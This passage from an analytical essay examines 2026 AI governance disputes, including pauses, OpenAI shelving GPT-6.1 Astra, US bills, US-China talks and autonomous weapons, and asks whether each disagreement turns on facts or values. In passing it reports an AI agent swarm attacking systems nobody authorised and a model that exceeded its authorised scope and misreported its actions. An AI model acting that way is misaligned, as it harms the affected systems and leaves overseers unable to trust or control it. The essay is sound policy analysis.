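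So the argument over the yardstick is mainly factual, and this verdict is fairly secure. It doesn't extend to the argument over the limits themselves. Altman had already written in April, in *Our principles* (2026), that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers before going further. He and Amodei have agreed on this general idea for months without agreeing on a limit.

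### Should a company pause alone?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. On 18 November, the day before the company went public, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

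The signatories want very different things. They include the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI; Nate Soares, whose research institute has long warned of extinction; and Guillaume Verdon, who helped found a movement to speed up technology under the name Beff Jezos. Verdon and Soares can both object to a company that gathers power in the name of safety, but they would probably give it opposite advice, so their agreement looks like Mongin's spurious unanimity. If all the signatories accepted a forecast that self-improving AI was very dangerous, the campaigners would want every company to stop, while some of the accelerationists might prefer Anthropic's position to the campaigners'.

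Amodei wants to continue building AI because he thinks its benefits will be enormous, he thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers build AI, rather than being fixed. He also argues that a careful company at the frontier can improve the others. He asks people who choose Anthropic over a competitor because of a safety practice to tell the competitor, which he says then becomes much more interested in that practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

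Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI industry has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe if Anthropic keeps building. Amodei might expect the risk to rise to 12% if Anthropic stopped, because less careful companies would take its place. A critic might expect it to fall to 8%, because other companies would feel less pressure to hurry. They agree on the current risk and both want to minimize it, but they disagree about whether Anthropic should continue. To settle this, they need forecasts of the risk both if Anthropic continues and if it stops, but only the forecast for the choice Anthropic makes could ever be scored.

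Amodei revised his position in response to new evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

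The factual view predicts a change like this. Amodei's account of his values didn't change, but he revised his estimates of the danger and of what researchers could do with more time. In terms of Bostrom's model, he came to think that safety research would reduce the risk faster during a slowdown now than it would have during one in 2023.

Anthropic's actions changed less than Amodei's argument. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to develop better ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that comparison, Anthropic gave up part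 of a typical lead, but probably not all of it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic says it would expect these numbers to shift if companies coordinated to slow down, which suggests that it would do more if others did too. If so, its present choices partly reflect its competitors' behaviour and not only its view of the danger.

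Outsiders can check only some of this. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted the evidence to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

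Rivalry is probably the main obstacle to a long unilateral pause, although Amodei also says one would be undesirable. The most important factual question is how other companies would respond. Anthropic's case for continuing would be weaker if forecasts showed that they would slow down too. A forecast that they would speed up would weaken its critics' case, but it wouldn't satisfy signatories who object to any private company taking this risk on everyone's behalf.

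### Should OpenAI have released GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI's decisions about its Astra model in the late summer of 2026 look much more like responses to evidence. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August that early signs suggested Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. It had defined that level in advance in its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities. After more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached it. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI released the model in September.

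OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, but shelved it. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model scored below its predecessor on two evaluations, which measured whether it stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do and whether it reported its actions truthfully (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

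Almost nobody seems to have argued that OpenAI should have released the model anyway. One reason may be that waiting was cheap. Suppose a company can release a flawed model now, or a repaired one a little later. If the delay costs it a fraction *k* of the gain *B*, and the repaired model is safe, then waiting is worth (1 − *k*) × *B* instead of 0. Releasing now is better only if

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L* > (1 − *k*) × *B*

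which simplifies to

*p* < *k* × *B* / (*B* + *L*).

The usual threshold is multiplied by *k*. If the delay loses a tenth of the gain (*k* = 0.1), Alma's threshold falls from 1% to 0.1% and Carl's from 20% to 2%. Both would therefore wait if a test showed a 5% risk, although they disagreed at that risk when the alternative was never to build. People with very different values can easily agree on a short delay. They don't need a precise forecast either, because Alma and Carl would both wait at any risk above 2%.

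OpenAI's delay seems to have been short. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the next version, on 17 November, seven weeks after news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. It also had other products to sell in the meantime, having launched three new models in September alone (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, 2026). A model that misreports what it has done is both dangerous and a bad product, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 as well as a safety one.

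The remaining dispute is over who should decide. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for making it. Better test results can't resolve this objection, although a forecast of how often companies would release models that fail such tests might make it more or less urgent. Whether to release the model was mainly a factual question, and this is probably the safest of the six verdicts.

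### Should the American government be able to block a model?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would take such decisions away from companies. None of the three is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, whereas Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

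The White House's position is harder to determine. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. But all three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, and Axios reported in June that the White House and members of Congress had relaunched an effort to block state AI laws. Also in June, the government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The administration is evidently willing to restrict a model when it sees a reason to, but it is less clear whether it would accept a regulator with a permanent duty to do so.

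Some of the disagreement comes from different expectations. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues that policymakers used to judge AI by what it could do at the time, so they saw it as something like another consumer app. He says safety advocates, including Anthropic, therefore asked only for modest measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls. By November he was asking for compulsory testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

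But some people would reject Amodei's proposed laws even if they accepted his forecasts. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals have met with "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic. An opponent might agree that AI is dangerous but think Amodei's rules would mainly protect his company from competitors. Others may fear officials more than companies. Suppose a forecaster says a regulator would halve the risk of a serious accident, but there is a one in five chance that a future president would use the regulator to punish a company for its politics. Two voters could accept both estimates and still disagree about whether to create the regulator.

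Forecasts of timing could change some positions more easily. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. In September, Amodei warned about a swarm of AI agents between March and September 2027. If he is right, a supporter of the bill should want a faster one, or emergency powers in the meantime. If dangerous systems are ten years away, 18 months is a sensible time to prepare. Patel and Erdil both follow the subject closely, but they still disagree about dates by years.

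Foreign competition also complicates this dispute. A member of Congress who expects China to release whatever an American regulator blocks will see less benefit in blocking it. A forecast of how soon a Chinese company could match a blocked model would help, because delaying a danger by two years is worth much more than delaying it by two months.

Values and facts both seem important in this dispute, but it is hard to tell which matters more because most of the people involved have given neither a probability nor a threshold. A politician may also oppose a bill because of donors, party loyalty or the coming change of power in Congress.

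### Should the United States and China agree on limits?

Amodei wants the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety, with serious attention to whether each can check the other's compliance. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed the move. That month, Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared international standards.

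None of this limits AI capability. A hotline is useful whether the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 50%, it is inexpensive, and using it doesn't set either country back in the race. A limit on capability would require each government to give up something valuable on the assumption that the other was doing the same. In the earlier model of a race, that assumption can be hard to meet, especially when the forecast risk is low.

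Fear of an authoritarian victory affects the calculation in two opposite ways. In the same model, winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9, and the risk of catastrophe is 5%. The next table shows what happens when a leader who valued losing the race at −0.5 comes to value it at −2.

| | Losing costs 0.5 | Losing costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a joint pause, compared with a race | 0.21 | 0.93 |
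| Loss from pausing while the rival races, compared with racing too | 0.71 | 1.43 |

A leader who dreads losing the race has more than four times as much to gain from a treaty that works, and twice as much to lose from one that fails. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is therefore a reason to want a treaty if someone can verify compliance, and otherwise a reason to race.

The most useful forecast would estimate how quickly inspectors could detect a secret training programme. If the American and Chinese governments both believed that inspectors would find one within a month, each would have much less to fear from signing an agreement. Export controls may help to keep the United States ahead, which gives it more to bargain with, but China may conclude that the Americans want an agreement that preserves their lead. A forecast that the controls would keep China years behind might make American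 leaders less interested in a deal and Chinese leaders more suspicious of one.

Strategic incentives are probably the main obstacle here. We can be only moderately confident of this, because neither government appears to have published an estimate of the danger. If one of them privately puts the risk of catastrophe at well under 1%, it may not want a joint limit even with perfect inspections, and the dispute would be more factual than it looks.

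### Should there be binding rules for autonomous weapons?

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments left open whether it would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

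A forecaster could estimate how many civilians autonomous weapons would kill compared with weapons that people control. This might persuade a government that cares mostly about casualties. But many people who want a ban think a machine should never decide to kill a person, so they could accept that the weapons rarely make mistakes and still want the ban, like Europeans who would refuse genetically modified food even if they knew it was safe. And a general who needed the weapons to stop an enemy's drones might still want them even if the forecaster expected them to be less accurate than soldiers.

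The actions of the large military powers suggest that they are planning for the weapons whatever the diplomats agree. According to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the American military aims to have a new command for its drones running by 1 October 2027, when the experts in Geneva will still have more than a year to finish their draft. The Pentagon may expect rivals to build such weapons anyway, and it would be reluctant to bind itself to a rule that Russia or China might ignore.

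The conference works by consensus, so a few reluctant governments can hold up a rule that most would accept. Its slow progress therefore reflects their positions more than the average government's. Strategic incentives probably matter most to these governments, and the moral question to campaigners and many smaller countries. Forecasts seem less likely to settle this dispute than any of the other five, though estimates of the risk of accidental escalation, such as two drone fleets starting a battle that neither government wanted, might lead even rivals to accept a narrow rule.

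### What the parties did when evidence changed

| Dispute | Main source of disagreement | Forecast most likely to change a position | Confidence in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed limits on capability | Facts about the yardstick, then probably rivalry over the limits | How much models with the same loss will differ in dangerous abilities | Fairly high for the yardstick, low for the limits |
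| Pausing alone | Rivalry, and facts about how other companies would respond | Total risk if Anthropic stops, compared with the risk if it continues | Moderate |
| Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra | Facts about the model, with values dividing people over who decides | How often the model would deceive users or exceed its instructions | Fairly high |
| Government power to block models | Values and facts | Chance of serious harm before a law takes effect | Low |
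| Limits agreed with China | Rivalry | How quickly inspectors would detect cheating | Moderate |
| Autonomous weapons | Values and rivalry | Risk of accidental escalation | Moderate |

These verdicts rest largely on what people wrote, and the companies' leaders wrote for investors, regulators and potential recruits as well as for each other. Amodei published the second part of his essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. A company that cared only about its reputation could have described the same fears and announced the same delay.

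The companies' behaviour after the Hugging Face incident is more informative, because OpenAI and Anthropic both became more cautious despite competing fiercely. OpenAI paused some of its training and later shelved a model, and Anthropic delayed training and invited in outside evaluators. Amodei wrote that every company should act as if the incident had happened to them. If rivalry decided everything, Anthropic might instead have used its competitor's accident to get ahead. This supports the view that evidence changes decisions, although public criticism and the threat of regulation could have had the same effect.

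However, the known delays lasted weeks, in an industry where the leading companies are months apart. An executive who sincerely feared a catastrophe but also feared falling behind would choose delays of about that length, and so would one who wanted credit for caution while giving up as little as possible. Outsiders could tell the two apart only if a delay began to hurt the company, for example if a rival released a much better model in the fourth week and the company still waited until the sixth.

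The case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that evidence settles a dispute most easily when a company has set a standard beforehand. The company then decides how much risk is acceptable before anyone knows which product will fail, and the staff only have to establish a fact. A standard also gives somebody a decision to make when the result arrives, which the American cities lacked for most of the new messages they had tested. The clearest example is the earlier Astra model, because OpenAI had written down the "Critical" level and what would follow from it. The standard for GPT-6.1 was looser, since Jain compared the model with its predecessor, but that basis for comparison still existed before the tests.

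Anthropic's decision in February is a counterexample, because it dropped commitments to pause that were also standards set in advance. The difference may be how hard the standards were to meet. OpenAI's rules led to extra safeguards in one case and a delay of weeks in the other, and it could meet them without help from competitors. A unilateral pause has no fixed end and becomes harder to sustain as rivals advance. So a standard set in advance probably helps when compliance is easy and doesn't depend on what others do, but one company's promise does little to prevent a race.

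The limits Altman and Brockman propose would be a harder test than either case because, although the standards would be set in advance, a company that obeyed one could lose its lead to a company that didn't. If the companies agree on a number and an outside body checks compliance, the first company to reach the limit before its safeguards are ready will have to choose publicly between obeying the limit and keeping its competitive position.
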